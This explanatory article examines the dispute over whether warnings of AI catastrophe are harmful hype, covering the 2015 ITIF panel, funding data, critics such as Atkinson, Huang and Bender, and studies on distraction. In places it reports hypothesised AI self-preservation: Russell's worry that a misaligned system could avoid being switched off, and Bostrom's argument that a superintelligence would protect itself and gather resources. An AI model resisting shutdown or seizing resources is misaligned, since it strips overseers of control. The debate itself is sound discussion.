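# Is AI Safety Concern Harmful Hype? The Dispute over Alarm, Research Funding and the Comparison with Nuclear Weapons

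## What the dispute is about and how it began in 2015

Since about 2014, scientists, technology executives and policy analysts have argued in public over warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. Some critics think the warnings scare away the people who fund AI research, while others think they exaggerate what AI can do. Those who give the warnings reply that the danger is real and that too little money is spent on preventing it. They often cite nuclear weapons as the closest precedent.

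Much of this dispute came out in Washington on the morning of 30 June 2015, when the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that campaigns for faster innovation, brought five people together to discuss whether machines might threaten humanity. ITIF's invitation, *Are Super Intelligent Computers Really A Threat to Humanity?* (2015), mentioned the fears of Elon Musk and Bill Gates alongside that year's films about murderous machines, and asked whether the sky was really falling.

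### The panel

Robert Atkinson, ITIF's founder and president, joined four researchers on the panel. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. Nate Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI under control. Manuela Veloso built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, and Ronald Arkin worked on robotics at Georgia Tech. The event was not neutral, since Atkinson's own organisation hosted it and two of the panellists had ties to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that pays for research on the risks of AI. Krakovna (2015) noted in *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares* that Russell and Veloso both held grants from the institute. Russell also sat on its board.

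Atkinson thought AI research should double or triple because AI would relieve poverty and cure diseases, and he complained that apocalyptic talk discouraged this, InsideSources reported. He said that dwelling on "doomsday scenarios" could dry up research funds or set off a backlash that halted progress, according to ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?*, the think tank's own account of the day. He also doubted the scenarios themselves, saying in CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) that machines might become incredibly intelligent but would have no intentions of their own for "a very long, long time". He accused some of the others of Luddism, a term that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s.

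Russell worried about AI systems that take in more information than a person can and look further ahead, but whose goals do not exactly match that person's. In remarks that CIO reported, he argued that such a system would be a problem because it could also find ways to avoid being switched off. Giving it the right goals is hard, partly because people do not agree on their values. He described his own field as driving towards a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol before the edge. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that he compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change, saying that innovation created both problems and that both have a point past which the damage becomes irreversible.

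Soares said that thousands of person-years and billions of dollars went into making machines more capable each year, while very little time went into getting them to conform to human goals. He denied that he was calling for a stop. Asked to justify the alarm, he said that even a five per cent chance of AI wiping out the human race would be an enormous matter, according to InsideSources' report. He did not say that catastrophe was likely. He conceded to Atkinson that the press sensationalised the subject, and complained that he could hardly appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator.

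Veloso was the most sceptical of the academics about how far the technology would advance. She said that a robot that played superb football in 2050 would still not know how to scramble an egg. She did not expect anyone to combine abilities such as language and planning in one machine, though single AI systems now do both. She also pointed out that people die texting while driving, yet nobody proposes to remove texting from phones. She still asked for safety research, and for more money to build protections into future systems.

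Arkin, himself a roboticist, called roboticists "an arrogant crew" and said society could not leave these decisions to them. Afterwards he suggested to FedScoop that researchers applying to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science, should explain the social implications of their work in their applications. Under his proposal, no ethics panel would judge the answers. He also wanted the basic research to go ahead, because without it there would be no technology to make safe.

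The panellists agreed on more than their rhetoric suggested. None of them wanted AI research to stop, and all of them, including Atkinson, wanted some work on safety. Atkinson even accepted that society should give up a benefit if the risk proved too high. Their guesses about when machines might reach superhuman intelligence ranged from 5 to 150 years, which could support either side. They disagreed about how urgent the safety work was and whether people could call for it publicly without doing damage.

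The two sides now agree on less. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

### The year before the panel

In the summer of 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a machine much cleverer than people would be very hard to control. He argued that such a machine would have reason to protect itself and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (Pasick, 2014, *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*). In October he told an audience at MIT that AI researchers were "summoning the demon". In December the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence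 could end mankind* reported the physicist's prediction that a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself faster than biological evolution could keep up.

The researchers' own statement, an open letter, was much milder. More than 70 scientists had signed it by 11 January 2015, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies threats to human survival. Thousands more signed later. The letter, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not mention extinction. Its signatories asked for research "not only on making AI more capable" but also on making it beneficial. They included the founders of the AI company DeepMind and the heads of several industrial laboratories. Musk then gave the institute $10 million for such research, as Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter*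 (2015) announced.

By March, Fortune's *Forget the naysayers, robots pose no threat to humanity, these experts say* (2015) had already divided the debate into two camps, the worried and those who thought the worry overblown. But agreeing with Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race was very different from supporting the letter's request for a research programme, and this division obscured the difference.

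### The basic terms

The dispute centres on the claim that superintelligence would be an existential risk if people built it without knowing how to control it. Superintelligence means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

Capability research is work on making AI systems able to do more, while AI safety research is work on making them do what people intend and preventing large-scale harm from them. Soares complained about the ratio between the two. One project can serve both purposes, since a system that follows instructions more reliably is also a more useful product. Any count of safety funding therefore depends on how one classifies such projects.

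An AI winter is a period when funding for AI research and interest in it fall sharply. The field had been through such periods before 2015, so people who remembered them took a warning about losing funding seriously.

Two more terms in the dispute are loaded. Hype here means claims about a technology, whether fearful or hopeful, that go beyond the evidence available at the time. Alarmism is the critics' word for warnings that they think exceed the evidence. Part of the dispute is whether a given warning deserves that label.

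### Who pays for AI research

AI research began with private money, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of public support for computing in the United States. A $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation funded the 1956 summer project at Dartmouth that gave AI its name and first agenda, and companies paid for their own researchers to attend. But IBM soon lost interest, and the government became the main funder. The Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, opened a computing office in 1962 and provided most of the country's support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. One DARPA project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. With so few funders, a change of mind in one office could hurt much of the field.

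Public funding has grown since then. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tracked AI-related research funding from the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. The two agencies' combined total rose from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, according to ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021).

Private funding grew much faster. Universities and companies did roughly equal shares of AI research until the early 2000s, according to Eastwood's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, which summarises work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. The share of new AI PhDs going into industry has risen from about a fifth to about 70 per cent in two decades. In 2021 all the US government agencies outside defence together spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research, the same amount Google spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Stanford HAI's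 annual *AI Index Report 2026* attributes 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 to industry and one to academia.

American private investment in AI far exceeds public spending, though the usual comparison exaggerates the difference in dollars. Stanford HAI compares $20.4 billion of public spending over twelve years (2013 to 2024) with $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 alone. For 2024, the latest year with both figures, its data imply about $5.9 billion of public money and $110 billion of private money, a ratio of nearly nineteen to one. This ratio is still imprecise, because the private figure measures investment in AI companies, which may spend it on sales staff or electricity as well as research. The public figure also depends on what counts as AI. For 2019, Stanford HAI's totals imply about $0.8 billion for the whole federal government, half of what the OECD economists found at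 two agencies.

In the year of the panel, corporate investment in AI worldwide was $25.4 billion, by Stanford HAI's count, which includes mergers and share offerings. So private money probably already made up most of the funding for AI when Atkinson spoke, and it now makes up the overwhelming majority.

"Harm to funding" means something different for each kind of funder. A frightened legislature can cut a science agency's budget or attach conditions to it, and the loss then falls mostly on universities. The UChicago Data Science Institute's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America's AI superiority* argues that federal grants pay for risky early ideas and private money develops the ones that work. If that is right, the loss would be real even now. Companies fund research out of expected earnings, which talk of catastrophe hurts only if customers stay away or lawmakers restrict the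 product. Investors might even take a warning about AI's power as a reason to buy. Philanthropists may give because of the warnings, as Musk did; FedScoop reported that $7 million of his money went to researchers on AI risk in the week of the panel.

### Three questions that get confused

The dispute is about whether the warnings are true, whether they reduce funding, and whether the comparison with nuclear weapons is a good reason to pay for safety work. Speakers on all sides switch between these questions, often within a sentence, but answering one does not settle the others.

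Whether the warnings are true depends on what AI will be able to do, when, and whether people will be able to control it. Atkinson's "very long, long time" concerns only the timing. It does not rebut Soares's argument, which rests on only a small chance of a very bad outcome, or Russell's, which is about what happens if the research succeeds, whenever that happens. It is relevant to how much to spend now, since a problem a century away may leave time to wait for better tools.

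Legislators, executives and investors decide whether the warnings reduce funding, and they may cut it in response to a true warning or raise it in response to a false one. In 2015 Atkinson feared that the warnings would frighten funders away. ITIF's *Are We in the Middle of an AI Boom or Bubble?* (2026) summarises a later article in which he attributes a possible setback to the familiar cycle of inflated expectations followed by disillusionment. These are different mechanisms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, called the fear for AI funding the truly unfounded worry. If funding did fall, whether that counted as harm would depend on whether the warnings were true, and someone who expects capability research to lead to disaster would not regret a cut to it.

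A nuclear analogy is any argument that draws a conclusion about AI from the history, physics or governance of nuclear technology, and people have used such analogies to make different claims. Musk's tweet was about the size of the danger, while Russell's remark, which also cited climate change, was about irreversibility. Neither claim establishes how much funding to provide without further argument. If AI is dangerous in a way that has little in common with a bomb, the warnings could be true even though the analogy would be a poor guide to how to respond.

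Three views run through the rest of the dispute. The first is that warnings of catastrophe drive away money for AI by frightening legislators and investors, and could bring on another AI winter. ITIF (2016) pressed this view by giving its annual Luddite Award to the "alarmists". The second, which had no clear advocate on the panel, is that these warnings are themselves hype, because even fearful talk of all-powerful machines exaggerates what the technology can do. The third is that the possible harm from advanced AI is so large and so hard to undo that governments and companies should study it, guard against it and fund that work as seriously as they do for nuclear weapons.

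## The view that alarm drives away money for AI

Six months after the Washington panel, ITIF took up Atkinson's complaint in its annual Luddite Award, a mock prize for the government, organisation or person that has done most to obstruct new technology. On 21 December 2015 ITIF (2015) named ten candidates and opened an online poll. One candidate was a group of "alarmists", including Musk and Hawking, whom it accused of "touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse". Others included states that had banned red-light cameras and paper companies that opposed electronic labelling. In January 2016 ITIF announced that the alarmists had won with 27 per cent of the vote. An open poll shows which nominee the voters disliked most, but it is not evidence about research budgets.

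### Two claims about money

According to The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015), Atkinson wrote that a continued campaign against AI could "dry up funding for AI research", except for money to study how to "control, rather than enable AI". He asked which legislator would want to be known as "the godfather of the technology that destroyed the human race".

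He made two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that total funding will fall, because officials will not publicly support something that voters think might kill them. The second is that money will move from capability research to safety research. Suppose safety's share of all AI research money rises from 1 to 5 per cent. Capability research's share then falls from 99 to 95 per cent, and it loses money only if the total grows by less than about 4 per cent over the same period. If the total grows quickly, safety could take a much larger share and capability researchers would still have more to spend than before.

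Atkinson objected to Musk's public language, not to safety research itself. When he announced the award, he acknowledged that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk, including research to make AI safe. But he said Musk's language "spooks policymakers and the public" and so erodes support for research. ITIF added that panic could also discourage private investment.

He also thought it was too early to worry. Fully autonomous machines, if they ever came, were "more like a century than a decade" away, according to the nomination text that Gizmodo quoted. Funding control research in 2016 would achieve little on that timetable, but it might be worthwhile on a shorter one. So his second claim describes a harm only if his forecast is roughly right.

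### From a warning to a lost benefit

In June 2016, Atkinson (2016) argued in *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths* that alarm about AI would lead policymakers to slow it down. In his account, critics warn of disaster, and a "click-hungry media" repeats the warnings because they attract readers. The public, which understands the technology poorly, starts to believe them. Policymakers then become frightened and withhold money or tighten the rules, and everyone loses what the technology would have provided. A month later, ITIF said that the country was nearing a "tipping point" at which people might accept these stories as truth.

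Atkinson's summary gave little evidence for this sequence. Eight years later, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) made the fullest attempt to supply some in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*. A technopanic is an intense public and political reaction to a new technology, which critics of the reaction consider out of proportion. The paper accepts that AI can do real harm and that many of AI's critics argue soberly, but it objects to rhetoric meant to terrify.

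Nobody disputes that famous people warned about AI in 2014, 2015 and 2023. One open letter in 2023 asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and another compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues offer readership figures to illustrate the role of the press. A Guardian editor said that his paper's article on worst cases drew five times as many readers as its article on best cases. A Financial Times column on "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the paper's site that day. Both figures come from people tweeting about their own work, and neither measures how much AI coverage deals with catastrophe. But they do show that an editor who wants readers has a reason to commission more coverage of catastrophe.

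The polling evidence is better. Monmouth University asked Americans in 2015 and again in 2023 whether they worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. The share who were very or somewhat worried rose from 44 to 56 per cent. But Monmouth published the second poll in February 2023, before either of that year's open letters, so the letters cannot have caused the rise. ChatGPT had come out three months earlier, and people may have been reacting to it. Nearly half the public was already worried in 2015, the year of the Luddite Award nomination.

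Officials did react to the alarm. The primer counts more than 90 AI bills in American states by the middle of 2023 and nearly 600 by April 2024, with almost 100 more in Congress. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy suggested starting the discussion from the assumption that AI wants to kill us. But the counts include AI bills on every subject, and the primer's own examples of harsh measures mostly concern other fears. Italy banned ChatGPT for a month over privacy, and Senator Josh Hawley's plan for licences and lawsuits cited privacy, children and foreign adversaries. The primer acknowledges that most governments had yet to act on the calls for sweeping controls.

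A wider literature holds that frightened lawmakers make bad law. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that people have reflexively called for new laws and agencies in response to every new technology since the printing press. It cites the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote a book on lawmakers' tendency to legislate out of fear. This makes it plausible that fear leads to more rules, but does not show that it reduces research budgets.

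The argument's weakest step is the claim about funding itself. Atkinson offered a rhetorical question about legislators and the words "could potentially". The 45-page primer mentions research funding in only one sentence, which says extinction claims are "likely" distorting it. Neither names a legislature that cut an AI budget because of a warning, or an investor who withdrew.

There is more evidence that strict rules reduce innovation, though it comes from outside AI. *A Real Risk for Artificial Intelligence*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that rules written for hypothetical dangers deter companies, especially small new ones. It cites the French and German economies, which grew only a quarter as fast as the American and Chinese ones, and blames European regulation of digital technology. That is a poor comparison, since growth has many causes and America and China regulate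 their technology companies very differently. A more relevant study, by the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, looked at medical implants. According to the National Law Review, it found that when polymer suppliers faced a surge in liability risk, innovation fell among the firms down the supply chain that developed implants. Something similar could happen in AI, where thousands of companies build products on a few developers' models. But the polymer suppliers faced actual legal risk, and alarm about AI would have to become law before it could have the same effect.

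### What delay would cost

Atkinson thought that developing AI more slowly would slow income growth and progress in health care and the environment, and make public and private services worse. ITIF (2015) had warned in its report on the award nominees that a society that refuses to take risks will stagnate.

His report expected AI to raise productivity growth only modestly, but because growth compounds, this can be consistent with calling the cost of delay "enormous". If AI adds half a percentage point to annual growth and fear delays it by ten years, incomes end up about 5 per cent lower than they would have been, and they stay that much lower for as long as the extra growth continues. Losses in medicine are harder to recover, because a treatment that arrives ten years late does nothing for the people who died waiting. Those who warn about AI often say that a catastrophe would be irreversible,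 and supporters of faster development can reply that these deaths are too.

But a catastrophe would also destroy AI's benefits. Suppose those benefits are the same every year for a century. A year's delay loses one year of them, while a catastrophe at the start would lose all hundred. A delay that reduces the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point therefore preserves as much benefit, on average, as it loses, even before anyone counts the lives lost. At the panel, Soares had spoken of a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. In this comparison, delay does more harm than good only if the danger is very small or if delay does nothing to reduce it.

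Atkinson took the first option. The fifth of his myths was that machines would take over and perhaps exterminate humanity, and he answered that we will be lucky if they become smart enough "to make us a sandwich". He said that chips were improving more slowly and that progress was modest outside deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. Today's leading systems all rely on deep learning, so progress there turned out to matter more than the modest progress elsewhere. He added that people would never build machines as intelligent as themselves unless the machines were "largely safe", but Russell's worry at the panel was that the builders might be wrong about that safety.

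The report also proposed an "innovation principle", under which governments would assume that AI will be good on the whole and deal with risks "if and when they arise". This works well for faults that people can notice and repair, but it doesn't help with faults that prevent repair, which are the kind the warnings describe.

### The tech panic cycle

Grady and Castro (2023) put the argument in historical context in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, published by the Center for Data Innovation, ITIF's sister organisation. They claim that fear of a new technology rises and falls in four stages. In "Trusting Beginnings", only inventors and specialists know the tool, and the first critics imagine harms because they cannot yet point to real ones. In "Rising Panic", journalists and politicians repeat the fears until only the most outrageous claims get attention.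 Grady and Castro call this peak the "height of hysteria". "Deflating Fears" begins once people use the tool and find that most of the harms have not happened. In "Moving On", the critics shift their fears to something newer.

They illustrate this with printed books, recorded sound and film. Victorian newspapers blamed cheap novels for suicides and murders. In 1927 a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Fear of records led to one real restriction, in 1942, when the American musicians' union banned its members from recording. The public sided with the technology, and 73 per cent of Americans wanted legal action against the union. The union dropped the ban in return for royalties.

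These stories show that people have often feared harmless things, but they are less useful as evidence of the harm that fear does. The restriction on recording came from a union protecting its members' jobs, and Grady and Castro say that policymakers were unlikely to do much to restrict the earlier inventions. They think that politicians are readier to act now. That may be true, but then the past cases cannot show what happens when politicians do act. They also chose three technologies that turned out well, so their examples cannot help a lawmaker judge whether the next fear is unfounded.

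*Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*, ITIF's press release for the study, urged governments to hold off on any law aimed directly at generative AI until the last stage of the cycle. The sign of that stage is that people have stopped being afraid. If the harm were real, the stage might never come, and a government following this advice would keep waiting.

The study also shifted the view's focus from funding to regulation. In 2015 Atkinson had worried that legislators would not pay for AI research. By 2023 the main worry was that they would regulate AI products, and the 2024 primer argues that frightening language leads to strict rules which could "chill or cancel beneficial innovation". If fear fades by itself, as the cycle predicts, it should do only temporary damage to an annual budget, but it could do lasting damage through a statute, which stays in force until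 lawmakers repeal it.

### Huang on investment

The best-known advocate of the view is now Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies depend on. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensun Huang critiques 'well respected people'* reported that he said on a podcast in January 2026 that 90 per cent of the messaging was about doom, and that "we're scaring people from making investments in AI" that would make it safer and more useful. He also admitted that the pessimists say many sensible things.

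Atkinson had expected fear to push money towards safety, whereas Huang thinks it drives that money away. They seem to mean different kinds of work. Atkinson was talking about research into controlling AI, and Huang about ordinary engineering, which he expects to make AI safer as it improves. Hong (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil to AI* that Huang has compared AI with cars in this respect.

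Huang gave a better illustration in March, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026). Early generative AI often made things up, he said, and developers reduced this by teaching models to reason and to look up information. The same changes made the models good enough for people to pay for. Where the same work improves both safety and capability, anything that deters investment in capability also makes AI less safe. But better reasoning alone would make some systems more dangerous, such as the one Russell had described, which pursues the wrong goal and is clever enough to avoid being switched off.

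Huang's other statements in 2026 mostly described different harms. In the March interview he complained that "doomers" had deeply influenced Washington and that AI was losing popularity in the polls. He feared that America would adopt AI too slowly and fall behind, as he thinks Europe did in the last industrial revolution. That week he told a conference panel that "warning is good, scaring is less good", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026), but he did not say how to tell the two apart. By the beginning of May he was arguing that the country could run short of engineers if graduates avoid software engineering because they expect AI to take the jobs. He said this in an interview that Ma (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a 'God complex'*. In July he told Axios (2026) that scaring workers and companies away from using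 AI was a greater danger than the technology itself.

Any of these things may be happening, but only the January remark is about investment. A student's choice of another degree does not show that investors are withholding money, and fear of losing a job to AI is different from fear of extinction. Huang named no investor who had backed out, and his 90 per cent seems to be a figure of speech. In the March interview he said that doom talk helps those who spread it to raise funds. Alarm could both deter investment and help them raise funds if frightened investors moved their money from small companies to the large ones that give the warnings, but total investment would not necessarily fall.

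Huang holds his opponents to a stricter standard than himself. In September he dismissed an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes societal collapse. According to *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), Huang said the estimate was not "grounded on science" and told everyone to be "evidence based". Hinton himself had called such estimates a wild guess. Huang's claim about investors is also a guess, though researchers could check it more easily.

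### Who gains from the argument

Nvidia profits when others spend on AI. In September 2025 it announced plans to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, one of its own customers, according to Fortune (2025). It has also spent more than a year lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China, according to The National's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang blames CEOs with 'God complex' for AI stigma* (2026). Officials who think AI is dangerous are less likely to grant that permission. ITIF calls itself independent and nonpartisan, but technology companies are among its donors. Thierer, who co-wrote the primer, works for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and his co-author Barkley works for the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies.

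These interests are a good reason to check what the critics say, but they do not make it false. If fear were reducing investment in AI, Nvidia, which sells the chips, would probably be among the first to notice and would have good reason to complain. In March 2026, two months after Huang said that people were too scared to invest, Nvidia forecast $1 trillion of demand (Goldman, 2026, *Nvidia just forecast $1 trillion in AI demand*). Demand might have been even higher without the warnings, but the forecast does not suggest a shortage of buyers.

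It is not obvious whether alarm about AI hurts or helps Nvidia's business. Hong observes that more spending on protection against rogue AI agents would also sell chips, and in September 2026 the company released its own safety platform.

The critics, too, accuse their opponents of having a financial interest. According to TechSpot, Huang has said that executives who ask for regulation have "deeply conflicted" intentions, and Grady and Castro say that alarmists exaggerate because it brings in donations. If a financial interest were enough reason to dismiss a claim, Huang's claims would have to be dismissed as well.

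### What the view predicts

If alarm drives away money, AI funding should suffer after the two major waves of warnings, in 2014–15 and 2023. A fall would be the clearest sign, but funding could also rise and still be lower than it would have been without the warnings. A fairer test is whether AI budgets grow more slowly than those of similar fields that drew no warnings, and more slowly in countries where the warnings were loudest. Public funding should suffer first, because the mechanism Atkinson describes depends on legislators who fear for their reputations.

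If alarm drives away money, legislators who cut an AI programme should also mention danger in their debates and reports. If they complain instead about broken promises or poor results, then disappointment rather than alarm led to the cut. Earlier AI winters can be used to test this, because the reasons funders gave at the time are on record.

If Atkinson's second claim is right, safety's share of research money will grow and capability research will get less than it otherwise would have. In the newer version, about regulation, lawmakers will pass strict laws citing catastrophe, and investment will then move to places without them. If Huang is right that talk of doom frightens investors, the AI developers whose leaders warn most loudly should find it harder to raise money than rivals who keep quiet.

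## The view that warnings of catastrophe are themselves hype

Anyone who says that a product might kill everyone is also saying that it is immensely powerful. Atkinson thought such warnings would scare funders away, but other critics, most of whom think AI is much weaker than its makers claim, regard them as a sales pitch.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said in an interview for KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine* that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype". Boosters expect AI to solve all our problems and doomers expect it to kill us, but she said they hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end", because both believe that AI is a single thing and that its arrival is close and inevitable.

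### How danger could sell a product

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT was released, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, wrote an essay about what he called "criti-hype". *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, explains this as criticism that relies on hype about a technology and reinforces it. A critic who accepts a company's claims about its product, and adds only that the product is dangerous, helps to advertise it. The paper's example is emotion AI, software that supposedly reads people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act dealt with mass emotional manipulation, a worry the paper considers fanciful, until campaigners drew the drafters' attention to the harm such software was already doing.

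The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, applies the same reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly everything people can. It argues that companies use the promise that AGI is near to attract investment, and that warnings of existential risk often have the same effect because they portray flawed systems as all-powerful. The warnings also encourage the belief that America must keep these systems from China, which gives the government a reason to help American firms. OpenAI combined the promise and the warning in one sentence of its 2015 founding announcement, writing that it was hard to fathom how much human-level AI could benefit society and equally hard to imagine how much damage it could do.

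Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) that AGI is an illusion that distorts digital policy. He thinks people who fear AGI wrongly assume that a machine can have a general intelligence like a person's, that it would have desires and a will to survive, and that superior calculation would give it control over physical resources and institutions.

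His third point is the most useful, because even a brilliant machine would have to get electricity, money and cooperation from somewhere. His second point does not address Bostrom's argument, in which a machine protects itself only as a means to its goal.

At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, Huang said that people were talking so much about cybersecurity because the industry was about to launch products, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" he asked. Unlike the AI Now Institute, which describes companies that sell the dangerous technology, Huang was describing companies that sell protection from it. Nvidia released its own safety platform that month, so his charge applies to Nvidia too.

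Danger helps to sell a product only in some circumstances. People who warn of catastrophe argue that AI may be very capable and that its makers may be unable to control it. The second claim describes a defect, which should put off a business that wants a reliable tool. It might not put off an investor who expects to profit before the harm occurs, or who expects the harm to fall mainly on other people.

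A warning that helps sell something can still be true, so a critic who calls it hype has to show that it goes beyond the evidence. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, classifies any claim about AI performance or capability as hype if it lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. That definition would cover confident predictions of doom as well as confident predictions that machines will never be dangerous.

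### Expectations that end in disappointment

The critics allege four separate harms, and the evidence for them varies widely. One is that hype raises expectations the technology cannot meet. Thais cites self-driving cars. In 2015 Musk called self-driving almost "a solved problem", and in 2017 Huang said the industry could achieve it "right now". Companies invested heavily, but the cars did not arrive, and by 2022 one journalist had concluded that they were making no progress. The AI Now Institute gives another example, the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the American government spent a billion dollars, partly from fear that Japan would dominate AI. The institute says everyone now considers it a failure.

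These examples show that inflated promises can end badly, but they provide little evidence about warnings. Musk and Huang were promising something good, and Strategic Computing was driven by fear of a rival country rather than fear of the machines. A failed prediction of doom disappoints only people who had treated it as evidence of the technology's power. Whether disappointment caused the AI winters is a separate historical question.

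The self-driving example is also out of date. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) complain in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that people resist self-driving cars even though the cars are now safer than human drivers.

### Attention to present harms

Critics most often make the second allegation, that talk of extinction distracts people from the damage AI already does. In 2023 the editors of Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes this line to dispute it.

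*The AI Con* (2025), by Bender and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, opens with a forum on AI that Senator Chuck Schumer held in late 2023. Schumer began by asking everyone present for their "p(doom)", their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna argue that such estimates rest on fantasy and let powerful people imagine themselves as heroes while they ignore real victims. One victim was Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in front of his daughters in January 2020 because facial recognition software had wrongly matched his driving licence to a thief on video. Three years later the same police force arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after another false match.

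Both arrests show that present harms deserve attention. But they came before the open letters of 2023, so the letters cannot be why anyone neglected those harms.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the allegation in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with opening text, about existential risks from AI. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups.

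The existential headlines alarmed people, raising ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the headlines' effect on those ratings, with p-values in brackets, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

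| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | not measured | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | not measured | not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Their likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Their impact if they happen (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

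Only one of the seven effects is negative. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not appear again in the third study, which was larger. However, people in the second study rated only one statement of each kind, while those in the third rated all of them, and the full list may have reminded them of the immediate harms. Whatever they had read, people in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

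The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make ordinary people stop caring about bias or lost jobs. They do not measure the effect on a senator's time or a foundation's budget, which are limited in a way that concern is not. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

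The evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe distract politicians from current problems consists only of examples. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as catastrophic risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he is not a neutral judge, but he and his colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning a model's training data reduces bias and abuse but may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a developer with a fixed budget would have to choose between this and work on catastrophic risks.

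### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry, or some of the firms in it, shapes the rules to suit itself. Alarm about AI could help companies do this in two ways. Frightened officials may ask AI developers for advice, and the developers can recommend rules that cover imaginary future systems but leave today's products alone. Large companies may also ask for licences and tests that smaller rivals cannot afford. Mueller fears that alarm will centralise control over the digital economy, and Nature's editors complained that a narrow group of executives was dominating the discussion.

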